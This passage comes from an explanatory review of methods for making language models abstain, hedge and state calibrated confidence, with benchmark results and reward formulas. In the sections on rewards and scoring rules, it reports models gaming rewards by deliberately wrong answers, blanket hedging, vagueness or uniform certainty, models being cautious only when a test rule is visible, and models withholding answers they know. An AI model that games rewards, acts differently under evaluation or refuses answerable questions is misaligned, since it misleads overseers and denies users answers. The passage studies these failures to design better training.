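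Che and colleagues nevertheless recommend stated confidence, because a model that always answers in training can't learn to stop answering. They also reward correctness, and weight that reward more heavily than the penalty for poor calibration. On the same mixture of questions that had led the 1.5-billion-parameter model to stop answering, the share of questions answered at the chosen threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, they read the confidence from the model's internal activations with a linear probe and did not test confidence stated in words.

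The disagreement comes partly from different starting conditions. Mohamadi and colleagues' model could already solve most of the MATH problems, so answering was usually worthwhile and a collapse was unlikely except at high penalties. Che and colleagues chose questions on which answering everything loses points. A developer whose model mostly knows the subject, and who can choose one level of risk, has good reason to train abstention directly. Where the model is often wrong or the stakes vary, stated confidence is safer, although more answers are lost when the threshold is strict.

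## Hedging: uncertainty expressed in words and in long answers

A percentage or an "I don't know" suits a question with one short answer. But people also ask chatbots for biographies, summaries and travel plans, which contain many claims. The model's confidence may be high for most of these claims but low for a few.

Suppose a biography contains 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true. On average only one is false, but the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If a grader marks the whole biography wrong for a single falsehood, and the error penalty is 1, the model should write nothing, because 36% is below the 50% threshold. The reader would then lose an average of 19 true claims to avoid one falsehood. Real mistakes are rarely independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name gets several facts wrong at once, so the same number of errors falls in fewer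 biographies and more biographies have none.

A single confidence figure for the whole answer doesn't help much either. Suppose the model is 99% sure of 18 claims and 60% sure of the other two. The chance that all 20 are true is about 30%, but "30% confident" makes a mostly reliable biography sound worthless, and the reader can't tell from it which two claims to check. If the model leaves those two out, the chance that everything left is true rises to 83%. It can also keep them and write "possibly" beside each. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong scoring gives no credit for either approach.

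Hedging also has an advantage over abstention for short answers, because a model that hedges can give the answers it would otherwise withhold and mark the doubtful ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by abstaining, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in published studies of factual questions, it would still withhold about 28%.

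Defining hallucinations as only confident errors leaves hedged errors out of the count, but those false claims are still in the answer. Whether a hedged error does less harm depends on how readers respond to the hedge.

### Two standards for a hedge

Linguistic calibration means a model's wording matches the chance that its claims are right. If readers take "probably" to mean about 70%, about 70% of the claims a model marks "probably" should be true. Faithful hedging means the wording matches the model's own uncertainty, which Yona and colleagues define by how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again.

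A model can meet either standard and fail the other. Suppose it makes 100 claims. Of the first 50, 90% are true, and the model would repeat each one 90% of the time if asked again. For the other 50, both figures are 30%. If it writes "I'm about 60% sure" beside every claim, it is calibrated, because 60 of the 100 are true. But it isn't faithful, because it understates its confidence in the first 50 claims and overstates it in the rest.

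Conversely, a model that has learned a wrong date may give it every time. Saying "I'm certain" is then faithful, but a model that makes many confident errors like this is badly calibrated. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only better knowledge can remove them.

They also argue that faithful hedging is the easier standard to reach, because the model already contains everything it requires. That seems right in principle, but models still have to be trained to do it. They report that in a 2024 study, leading models mostly sounded confident regardless of their internal uncertainty. Later studies they cite found reasoning models better at expressing confidence, even though such models may hallucinate more.

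### Judging a paragraph by its reader

The early work dealt with single claims. Mielke and colleagues (2022) defined linguistic calibration for a reply that makes one claim, and *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) studied arithmetic problems. A grader can mark one answer right or wrong and compare the result with the confidence attached to it, but a paragraph has no single answer or confidence level to compare.

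Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, avoid this problem by scoring the reader's predictions. A reader sees a question and a paragraph from the model, then assigns a probability to each possible answer. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if those probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers the reader gives 40% turn out to be right about 40% of the time.

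Researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages. In the first, the base model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger language model merged them into one, giving each claim a confidence that reflected how often it had appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band and 5% another, the merged paragraph included both bands with matching levels of confidence. Fine-tuning on these merged paragraphs taught the model to hedge in its own.

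The second stage was reinforcement learning with the reward

reward = ln f(x, z)_y

where f(x, z)_y is the probability that the reader gives to the true answer, y. Suppose that, given everything the model has learned, a patient has condition A with a probability of 60% and condition B with a probability of 40%. A report that leads the reader to exactly those probabilities earns 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.67 on average. One that leaves the reader 99% sure of A earns −1.85.

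The logarithmic score led models to give wrong answers on purpose when it scored their confidence in answers they chose themselves. Here, the question and its true answer are fixed before the model writes anything. If the model writes a paragraph of deliberate nonsense, the reader assigns almost no probability to the true answer, and the model gets a very low reward.

Human readers would have been too slow and expensive for this stage, so Band and colleagues used two fine-tuned language models instead. One listed the answers a paragraph offered, and the other gave each a probability. This makes the reward a proxy, so they added a KL penalty to limit over-optimisation. They then tested the result on people, telling them to ignore anything they already knew about the answer.

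The comparison model had trained on the same trivia questions, with a reward for including the right answer. Readers of the hedged paragraphs made predictions that were much better calibrated and at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the advantage also held on science and biomedical questions. GPT-4's paragraphs were far more accurate than the small model's, but readers' calibration was about the same for both, so a model can hedge well without being very accurate.

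The trained model also wrote biographies of 500 people, a task it had not been trained on. Its claims were again better calibrated than the comparison model's, and more of them were true. Band and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to less precise claims, which are easier to get right. The model's biography of the Formula 1 designer Rory Byrne credits him with "significant contributions to the automotive industry" and says, "I am uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland." Byrne is South African, so the doubt was justified, but both suggested birthplaces are wrong.

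Many of the model's hedges were percentages, which are hard to misread, so the experiment is better evidence for stating confidence claim by claim than for using words such as "probably".

### Marking each claim

More recent methods attach a confidence to every statement in a long answer. In *LoVeC* (2025), the model rates each statement from 0 to 10, and a fact-checking system rates the statement's truth on the same scale. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the core of the reward for a statement with confidence c and truth f is

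f × ln c + (1 − f) × ln(1 − c)

At a confidence of 0.9, a true statement scores −0.11 and a false one scores −2.30. But the model chooses its statements, so it could score well by making only obvious ones, such as that a physicist studied physics, and rating its confidence in them 10. This may be why the training adds a reward for informativeness.

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) aim instead for faithful hedging. They convert the model's confidence in each assertion into a standard phrase, then either add the phrase after the assertion or have another language model work it into the sentence. Fine-tuning on these answers teaches the model to hedge without changing its beliefs about the content. The phrases depend only on the model's confidence, so the method doesn't require knowing which assertions are true.

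*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that the method improved the calibration of hedging. However, the hedging phrases can themselves be false. Any assertion with a confidence of 0.1 or less gets "It is impossible", which would include a guess at a birthday that has a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

Fixed examples of hedging, like labels for abstention, go out of date when later training changes what the model knows. Yona and colleagues add that a good hedge should give the reason for the doubt, since "I don't recall the year" and "it depends which John Smith you mean" call for different responses from the reader. A single confidence score can't distinguish between these reasons.

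### What readers make of hedges

For *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people put numbers on 14 expressions such as "very unlikely" and "very likely". The researchers placed the expressions in statements that nobody could check, so that participants' knowledge would not affect the numbers. As a group, participants gave higher numbers to expressions of greater likelihood.

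Individual readers differ more. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives examples of sentences that five people rated from 0 to 100:

| Wording | Lowest rating | Highest rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I cannot confirm …" | 25 | 45 | 35 |
| "If I recall correctly, it might have been …" | 45 | 65 | 55 |
| "I would say …" | 55 | 70 | 62 |
| "The general consensus is that …" | 60 | 80 | 70 |
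| A plain statement with no hedge | 70 | 85 | 78 |
| "I'm positive that …" | 85 | 95 | 90 |

With only five raters and one sentence for each wording, the averages mean little, but the disagreement between raters matters for training. If one reader takes a phrase to mean 45% and another takes it to mean 65%, a model that uses the phrase can't be calibrated for both. Band and colleagues' definition allows for this by tying calibration to a particular reader.

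Hedges change how much people trust an answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that an answer from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence.

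In a second experiment, the researchers had the models open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence rose with each step and with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long answer can therefore offset a hedge without adding better evidence.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. On these, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But people did no better at answering the multiple-choice questions. Across those experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. The hedges helped them recognize when to doubt the model, but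 they didn't know enough to find the right answer.

The wording of the hedge matters too. In a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, summarised in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), "I'm not sure, but…" reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but…" did. The language may also matter. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found high reliance on model answers in every language studied, but at significantly different rates.

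Villavicencio and colleagues also tested whether more detailed warnings help. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words with high uncertainty. All participants could follow links or search the web.

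| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the model | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| For the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| For each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| For each word | 73.0% | 64.8% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Shading made people agree with the model more often, and scores for each step made them check links and search less. Perhaps marking a few parts as doubtful made the rest look verified. Accurate hedges in words might do better, since these warnings were scores and colours, and models are often overconfident when they estimate their own uncertainty. Still, the result is a reason not to assume claim-by-claim uncertainty makes readers more careful.

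Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments. Records of real conversations show what users write next, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that users' beliefs and later decisions remain largely unobserved.

### Hedging everywhere

A model rewarded for hedging may learn to put "possibly" in every sentence. It would then seldom state a falsehood outright, but its readers would be no better at telling which claims to trust. Human raters tend to prefer confident answers, so their ratings discourage hedging, but they discourage it on false claims as well as true ones.

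Some existing rewards would encourage this. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its own method with two earlier rewards for long answers: a continuous factuality score, and the all-or-nothing check of Chen and colleagues, which gives no reward if any claim contradicts the retrieved pages. Under the all-or-nothing check, the model can earn the full reward by hedging everything if the checker doesn't count "possibly born in 1949" as a contradiction when the true year is 1944. If the checker ignores the word "possibly", the model gains nothing by adding it and does better to delete the claim.

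As with short answers, average calibration doesn't reveal the problem, but the logarithmic score does. These are the results for the 100 claims described above:

| Confidence stated | Calibration error | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for every claim | 0 | −0.67 |
| 90% for half, 30% for half | 0 | −0.47 |

A reward that prevents blanket hedging must measure whether the hedges separate true claims from false ones. A proper scoring rule applied to each claim does this. Band and colleagues checked for blanket hedging by plotting accuracy at each level of confidence, and found that their model used a wide range of confidence levels, each close to the actual accuracy.

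The reward also has to measure how much the reader learns, or the model can avoid risk by being vague. Scoring the reader's answer to a fixed question does this, because a phrase like "significant contributions to the automotive industry" doesn't help the reader name the teams Byrne worked for. But Band and colleagues' reward tested each paragraph on only one question, so the model lost little reward for vague sentences about anything else. Asking several questions about each paragraph would cover more of it.

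A reward for faithfulness alone has a different loophole. If it only compares the model's wording with how consistently the model answers, the model can get the maximum reward by settling on one answer to each question, right or wrong, and always sounding certain. To guard against this, Eikema and colleagues' method aims to leave the model's beliefs unchanged. A reward that can change those beliefs must also depend on whether the model's claims are true.

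A model might also pass these tests by learning a shortcut. Yona and colleagues warn that it could hedge whenever a prompt contains a rare name, without drawing on its own uncertainty. On most test sets, this would look like good judgement, because models know less about obscure people. To detect the shortcut, researchers need questions where it fails, such as questions about obscure people whose details the model has learned and about famous people for whom it lacks the requested fact.

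## Scoring that states the cost of a wrong answer

Training a model to abstain usually lowers its accuracy somewhat, and most well-known benchmarks rank models by accuracy. In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues propose that test-makers state the scoring rule in each question, so that the model can take the penalty for a wrong answer into account when choosing whether to answer. They call a question that states the rule an open rubric and one that doesn't a closed rubric.

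### What an open rubric adds

For an error penalty of 3, the added text tells the model to abstain if its answer is less than 75% likely to be right, and says that abstaining earns 75% credit. With no penalty, the text says that only fully correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. The rule can also be stated as points lost for errors, which gave similar results in a small trial. Kalai and colleagues mainly used credit for abstaining because they find that incentive easier to understand.

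If a model isn't told the penalty for a wrong answer, its score depends partly on how well it guesses that penalty. Suppose an examiner secretly takes off 3 points for each error, and two models have learned exactly the same facts. One treats errors as unpenalized and guesses when unsure, while the other treats them as heavily penalized and abstains. Their scores will differ widely, but only because they made different assumptions about the penalty.

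With an open rubric, test-makers also don't have to decide how serious each error is, because they can ask the same question several times with different penalties. A model that scores well at every penalty can adjust its caution to the stakes.

Kalai and colleagues want these instructions added to existing benchmarks. Tests for hallucination already exist but seldom appear on the main leaderboards, and OpenAI argues that one good test has little effect against hundreds that penalise models for expressing uncertainty. Adding the instructions requires no new questions. It also preserves the familiar accuracy figure, because when wrong answers carry no penalty, the instructions tell every model to guess and the score is ordinary accuracy.

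### The experiment with four models

Kalai and colleagues tested which scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt the consistency check described earlier, which reduces hallucination by making a model abstain when its two answers disagree. In February 2026, they ran the 4,326 SimpleQA questions through Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each cell below gives the average score per question without the check, then with it.

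| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

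The check lowers accuracy under normal scoring, but it raised every score once the rule was stated, including those at penalties of 3 and 9.

When the stated rule had no penalty for wrong answers, the instructions did not allow the models to abstain, so each model picked the better of its two answers instead. The resulting gains of one or two points show that a second attempt helps a little, but they are not evidence about abstention.

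An unstated penalty of 1 also makes the check worthwhile for all four models, so the penalty alone is enough to reverse the incentive. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed 10 right answers and 19 wrong ones per 100 questions, so it raises the score at any penalty above 10/19, or about 0.53. The threshold is lower for the other three models. Telling the models about the penalty of 1 raised their scores even without the check, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

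At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check scored below zero, so they did worse than a model that abstained on every question. A negative score means that a model's accuracy on the questions it attempted was below the confidence threshold, which is 75% at a penalty of 3 and 90% at a penalty of 9. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough.

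Kalai and colleagues interpret these negative scores as overconfidence. But a model could also score below zero if it accurately estimated its chance of being right and then failed to apply the rule. The scores alone are not enough to tell these causes apart.

The experiment used default settings and made no allowance for cost, so it is a poor basis for ranking the four models. It also depends on a single set of questions, SimpleQA. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that a Google spokesperson, discussing a study of the company's AI search summaries, said the benchmark contains incorrect information and doesn't reflect what people search for. Mistakes in an answer key matter more when errors carry a penalty. If 2% of the key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 0.98 without a penalty but only 0.80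 with a penalty of 9 for each answer marked wrong.

### What happens when guessing is free

Kalai and colleagues also reran the comparison between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, this time stating that there was no penalty for wrong answers. Under normal scoring, o4-mini had been more accurate.

| Model | Rule | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Unstated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
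| GPT-5-mini | Stated, no penalty | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Unstated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Stated, no penalty | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini moved ahead by 1.6 points, a small but statistically significant lead. The instruction hardly affected o4-mini, which had been guessing already.

The rerun also suggests that the questions GPT-5-mini had declined were mostly ones it would have gotten wrong. When told to guess, it gave 5.8 more right answers and 55.9 more wrong ones per 100 questions. If its other answers stayed about the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer.

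### Whether models follow the rule

Stating a penalty for wrong answers has no effect unless the model takes it into account. In its 2025 preprint, OpenAI reports that a leading open model gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday even though it was asked to answer only if it knew. Mohamadi and colleagues also found that stated penalties had little effect on the eleven models they tested.

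Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the proposal directly with the wording from the *Nature* experiment. The main test covered 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 short factual questions. With the threshold stated as 75%, all 12 scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

Moon then varied the threshold on 500 of the questions. A model that follows the rule should abstain at least as often at 90% as at 50%, but the average abstention rate was 5.5 percentage points lower at 90%. The reply format had a much larger effect. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line included, the rate changed by less than one percentage point between thresholds of 50% and 90%.

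A model that often abstains can therefore appear to be following the instruction when it is only responding to the wording. It may also withhold answers it knows. With the extra line and a threshold of 50%, the models answered 7% of the questions. Moon compared this with a filter outside the model. The filter took the model's own estimate that an answer was true, corrected it using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if the corrected estimate was above the threshold. It let through 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. But a filter corrected on one set of questions sometimes did worse on another set than abstaining every time.

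In another of Moon's tests, models didn't have to estimate their own chances of being right. The prompt included a model's earlier answer and the probability that it was correct, and the model had to decide whether to give that answer. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. Some also relied on their own assessment of the answer, which makes the result harder to interpret. Still, it suggests that small models have trouble applying the rule, in addition to judging their chances of being right.

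The four models in the *Nature* experiment are far more capable, and they did become more cautious as the threshold rose. Moon summarises other tests of large models, which gave mixed results. In one, models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. In another, models abstained at nearly the same rate across the stated penalties.

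Kalai and colleagues answer this kind of evidence in their article by presenting a range of stated penalties as a way to measure whether a model can adjust how often it abstains. A model that ignores the penalty should therefore do badly. This is a good defence of open rubrics as a test, but it doesn't show that stating the penalty will make models more truthful, and attempts to train models on stated thresholds have had limited success. Moon doesn't reject the proposal, but recommends that evaluators report whether a model's decisions respond to the threshold and which questions it answers, as well as how often it abstains.

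### Questions without a scoring rule

People who ask a chatbot a question rarely say how sure it should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and that closed rubrics are therefore closer to real use. They add that closed tests with penalties suited to each question could measure whether a model recognises which errors are serious, although the harms would be difficult to assess. A company could also state a confidence threshold in the standing instructions for a medical or legal product, so that users would not have to think about it.

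A greater danger is that a model learns to be careful only when it sees a scoring rule, since the rule is a sign of a test. Kalai and colleagues compare open rubrics to exams, noting that people guess more in exams than in everyday life. But a student who leaves blanks in an exam with negative marking may still bluff in conversation. If developers select models for high scores under open rubrics, those scores could become another proxy that stops tracking the goal.

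Moon's results illustrate this concern, because small changes in wording had large effects on how often models abstained. At a threshold of 75%, two paraphrases of the same rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A line that permitted abstention without giving a threshold produced 55%. Developers therefore also need tests that leave the penalty unstated, to see what a model does unprompted.

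Users and developers may also want more answers than the scoring assumes. Giving zero for an abstention is a convention, and someone who receives no answer may have to spend an hour finding one elsewhere. If an abstention costs c points, the confidence threshold becomes

t = (L − c)/(1 + L)

When a wrong answer loses 3 points, deducting 0.5 points for abstaining lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 75% to 62.5%. Under the usual convention, where abstaining scores zero, a blank paper outscored four leading models at error penalties of 3 and 9, even though a chatbot that never answers would be useless.

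An open rubric can accommodate this objection because it can state any penalty for a wrong answer, including none, and users who want guesses can ask for them. But developers still have to choose how a model behaves when nobody states a penalty. The commercial reasons for answering, including raters' preference for confident answers, affect that choice most.

### How AA-Omniscience counts hallucinations

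Some evaluators already penalise wrong answers, including Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. Its benchmark, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score and wrong answers lower it by the same amount, which is equivalent to an error penalty of 1. Abstentions don't change it, so a model that is right as often as it is wrong scores 0.

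The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong/(wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Because the denominator leaves out right answers, the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not the share of its answers that are wrong. By this definition, the normal SimpleQA results would give o4-mini a rate of 97% and GPT-5-mini 25%.

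When the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, models that make the same number of errors can have very different rates. Suppose one model gets 90 questions right and 9 wrong and abstains on 1, while another gets 10 right and 9 wrong and abstains on 81. The first model's hallucination rate is 90% (9 of 10), and the second's is 10% (9 of 90).

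A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* rankings, at 1%. OpenAI's post gives a reason why small models can do well. A model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas one with a little knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

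### Where models stood in November 2026

When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy. A year later, the top three in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* were Gemini 4 Carbon with 54, Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. An easier test doesn't explain the rise, because Artificial Analysis had removed questions that models had mastered in an October revision, which lowered most models' scores.

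Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, second only to Gemini 4 Argon's 4%. If the main score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its scale implies, the published figures are enough to work out the rest:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly right | Main score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 58.5% | about 4.5% | about 37% | 54 | 11% |
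| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 | about 70% |

Which model scores higher depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable 5.1 has higher accuracy, but the two models tie at a penalty of about 0.54, and Carbon scores higher at any larger penalty. With a penalty of 3, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

Carbon was right on about 93% of the questions it attempted. It would therefore score better than a model that always abstains, even at a penalty of 9, which none of the models in the *Nature* experiment did without the consistency check. The comparison is rough because the questions and instructions differ, but it suggests that a leading model can now be both knowledgeable and cautious.

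Argon's lower rate came with fewer right answers. Since it was not among the top three on the main score, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, but the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) described Carbon as the least likely to hallucinate, according to benchmarks. Tom's Hardware also treated Carbon's score of 54 as a sign that models are far from reliable at recalling information. Most of the gap between that score and 100 comes from questions Carbon did not answer, but a reader could easily take 54 for the percentage of its answers that are right.

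### Whether developers have changed their scoring

The main rankings have started to penalize wrong answers. Sebastian Raschka explains that version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations into one score, gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate a weight of 5%. If both count in proportion to their weights, a model with Carbon's results can expect to gain from answering one more question only when its answer is more than about 58% likely to be right.

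However, the formula can lower a model's score when it gets one more answer right. Suppose a model has 68 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 abstentions, roughly like Fable 5.1. These two measures then contribute 8.36 points to its index score. If the model turns one abstention into a right answer, the contribution falls to 8.35, because the denominator of the hallucination rate shrinks and the same 22 errors produce a higher rate. The benchmark's main score doesn't have this flaw.

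The other 85% of the index comes from evaluations of work such as coding and scientific research. Artificial Analysis has also tightened its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey. It now gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every criterion. But scoring such work zero still gives a model no reason to admit that it can't do the task.

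Developers have made their own changes. Anthropic has reported a net score with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. During training, Reflection gave Beam half credit for abstaining. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reports that Google has a test for unsupported claims and says Carbon is more transparent and honest. A company's own test results deserve less weight than independent ones, but independent results also suggest a change at Google. The Decoder reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate on the Artificial Analysis test was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3's.

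It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from new scoring rules. Developers may have reduced errors because customers complained, and better training methods became available over the same period. The measures in use also do less than Kalai and colleagues proposed. AA-Omniscience and Anthropic's net score each apply a single fixed penalty, so neither can test whether a model becomes more careful when the penalty for a mistake is larger.

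## What a calibrated, cautious model can still get wrong

Suppose a developer has trained a model to state its confidence, and software hides every answer below a chosen threshold t. It seems to follow that most of the answers users see will be true. The argument has four premises:

1. The grader's verdicts are correct.
2. The model's confidence matches those verdicts, so the grader accepts about 80% of the answers the model marks 80%.
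3. The match also holds on questions that were not in the training set.
4. Users see an answer only if the model's confidence is at least t.

Therefore, the share of true answers among those that users see is at least t.

If a model is calibrated, a share q of the answers it gives with confidence q are true, so the overall share of true answers equals its average confidence. If it answers only when its confidence is at least t, that average is also at least t, and so is the share of true answers.

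A calibrated model that answers only when it is at least 90% sure can still make many false statements. If it gives 1,000 answers and is 90% sure of each, about 100 are false. If it is 99% sure of 600 and 90% sure of the other 400, about 46 are false. The false answers read as fluently as the rest. If the model showed its confidence in each answer, readers would know which 400 need more care, but not which of those, about 40, are false.

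That is the outcome when every premise holds, and each of them can fail.

### When the grader is wrong

A model trained on a grader's verdicts learns to predict those verdicts, including any mistakes that follow a pattern. These systematic mistakes do more harm than random ones. If a grader gets 3% of its verdicts wrong at random, the model can't predict which ones, so at worst it learns to state 97% confidence when it should be certain.

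Suppose the grader is a language model that has wrongly learned that knuckle cracking causes arthritis. Under the RLCR reward for correct and well-calibrated answers, making this false claim with 99% confidence earns almost a full point, while denying it with 99% confidence loses 0.98 points. The reward therefore favours stating the falsehood with near certainty. This case is hypothetical, but TruthfulQA showed that models can repeat popular misconceptions, and a grader pretrained on similar text may have learned the same ones as the model it grades.

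A calibration test that uses the same grader won't reveal the fault. Suppose a grader accepts every true answer and half of the false ones, and accepts 90% of the answers that the model marks 90%. If x is the share of those answers that are true, then

x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.9

so x is 0.8. The model looks perfectly calibrated, but one in five of these answers is false.

Long answers are harder to mark than short ones. For *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long answers with citations, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of verdicts about whether a cited source supported a claim. An automatic judge that could read the full sources agreed with the students' consensus on 87.9%, and an older method that sees only search-result snippets agreed on 81.8%.

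The better judge therefore differed from careful readers on about 12% of verdicts, which is more than the 10% of answers that a 90% threshold allows to be false. The sample is small, and in some of these cases the judge may have rejected a supported claim. Still, a developer who relies on such a judge can't be sure a model has met a 90% standard.

The checker that Chen and colleagues used in training, which fails an answer only if retrieved pages contradict it, can also miss errors because the pages may not cover them. Before training, the researchers collected up to ten web pages for each request by searching with a reference answer. The checker then compared the model's reply with the eight passages that best matched it. If the model invented a detail on a point that the reference answer didn't cover, there might be no page to contradict it. The researchers dropped requests with fewer than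 three pages, which removed the worst cases. An imperfect checker can still help a lot. By their measurements, training with this one reduced the hallucination rate in long answers by 39.3%, though more than a third of the claims remained unsupported.

Some questions have answers that can't be checked. Kalai and colleagues expect unlisted birthdays to stay unanswerable even with web search, and nobody can write an answer key for why a particular marriage ended. Developers tend to leave such questions out of training, but a model may still write "90% sure" about the marriage, as it learned to do with trivia and mathematics. That number isn't based on how often such answers were right, and no test could show that it was wrong.

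### Confidence that barely varies

Even with a perfect grader, reinforcement learning may not make a model's confidence match the grader's verdicts, because it can adjust only the confidence levels the model actually states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per question from three small open models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and even most wrong answers had high confidence.

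They then trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR. Its calibration error (ECE) fell, but its ranking score (AUROC) did not rise. The training brought the model's confidence closer to its average accuracy without making it a better guide to which answers were wrong.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the size of the training updates. If the model states a certain confidence with probability π, the push towards stating it more often is

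π × (u − J)

where u is the expected reward for stating that confidence and J is the average reward over all the confidences the model might state. Consider an answer with a 20% chance of being right. Stating 20% loses 0.16 points on average for poor calibration, and stating 95% loses 0.72, so the model would do much better to state 20%. But if it states 20% once in a thousand times and 95% otherwise, the push towards 20% is only about 0.0006. If it already stated 20% a fifth of the time, the push would be about 0.09.

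The smaller model that Tan and colleagues trained with RLCR did get better at ranking its answers, so not every model has this difficulty, but it has appeared in more than one experiment. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that even after training for calibration, stated confidences cluster on a few values that right and wrong answers share. It proposes computing confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens instead of having the model write a number.

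Wang and colleagues instead fine-tune the model to use a wider range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 answers to each question and label each answer with a confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's result, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, its right answers are labeled 60% and its wrong ones 10%. The labels still average 20%, but they distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model learns to reproduce the reasoning only from right answers. They report that, across 16 sets of questions, this step improved both calibration and ranking for all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried, while accuracy stayed similar.

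### Unfamiliar subjects

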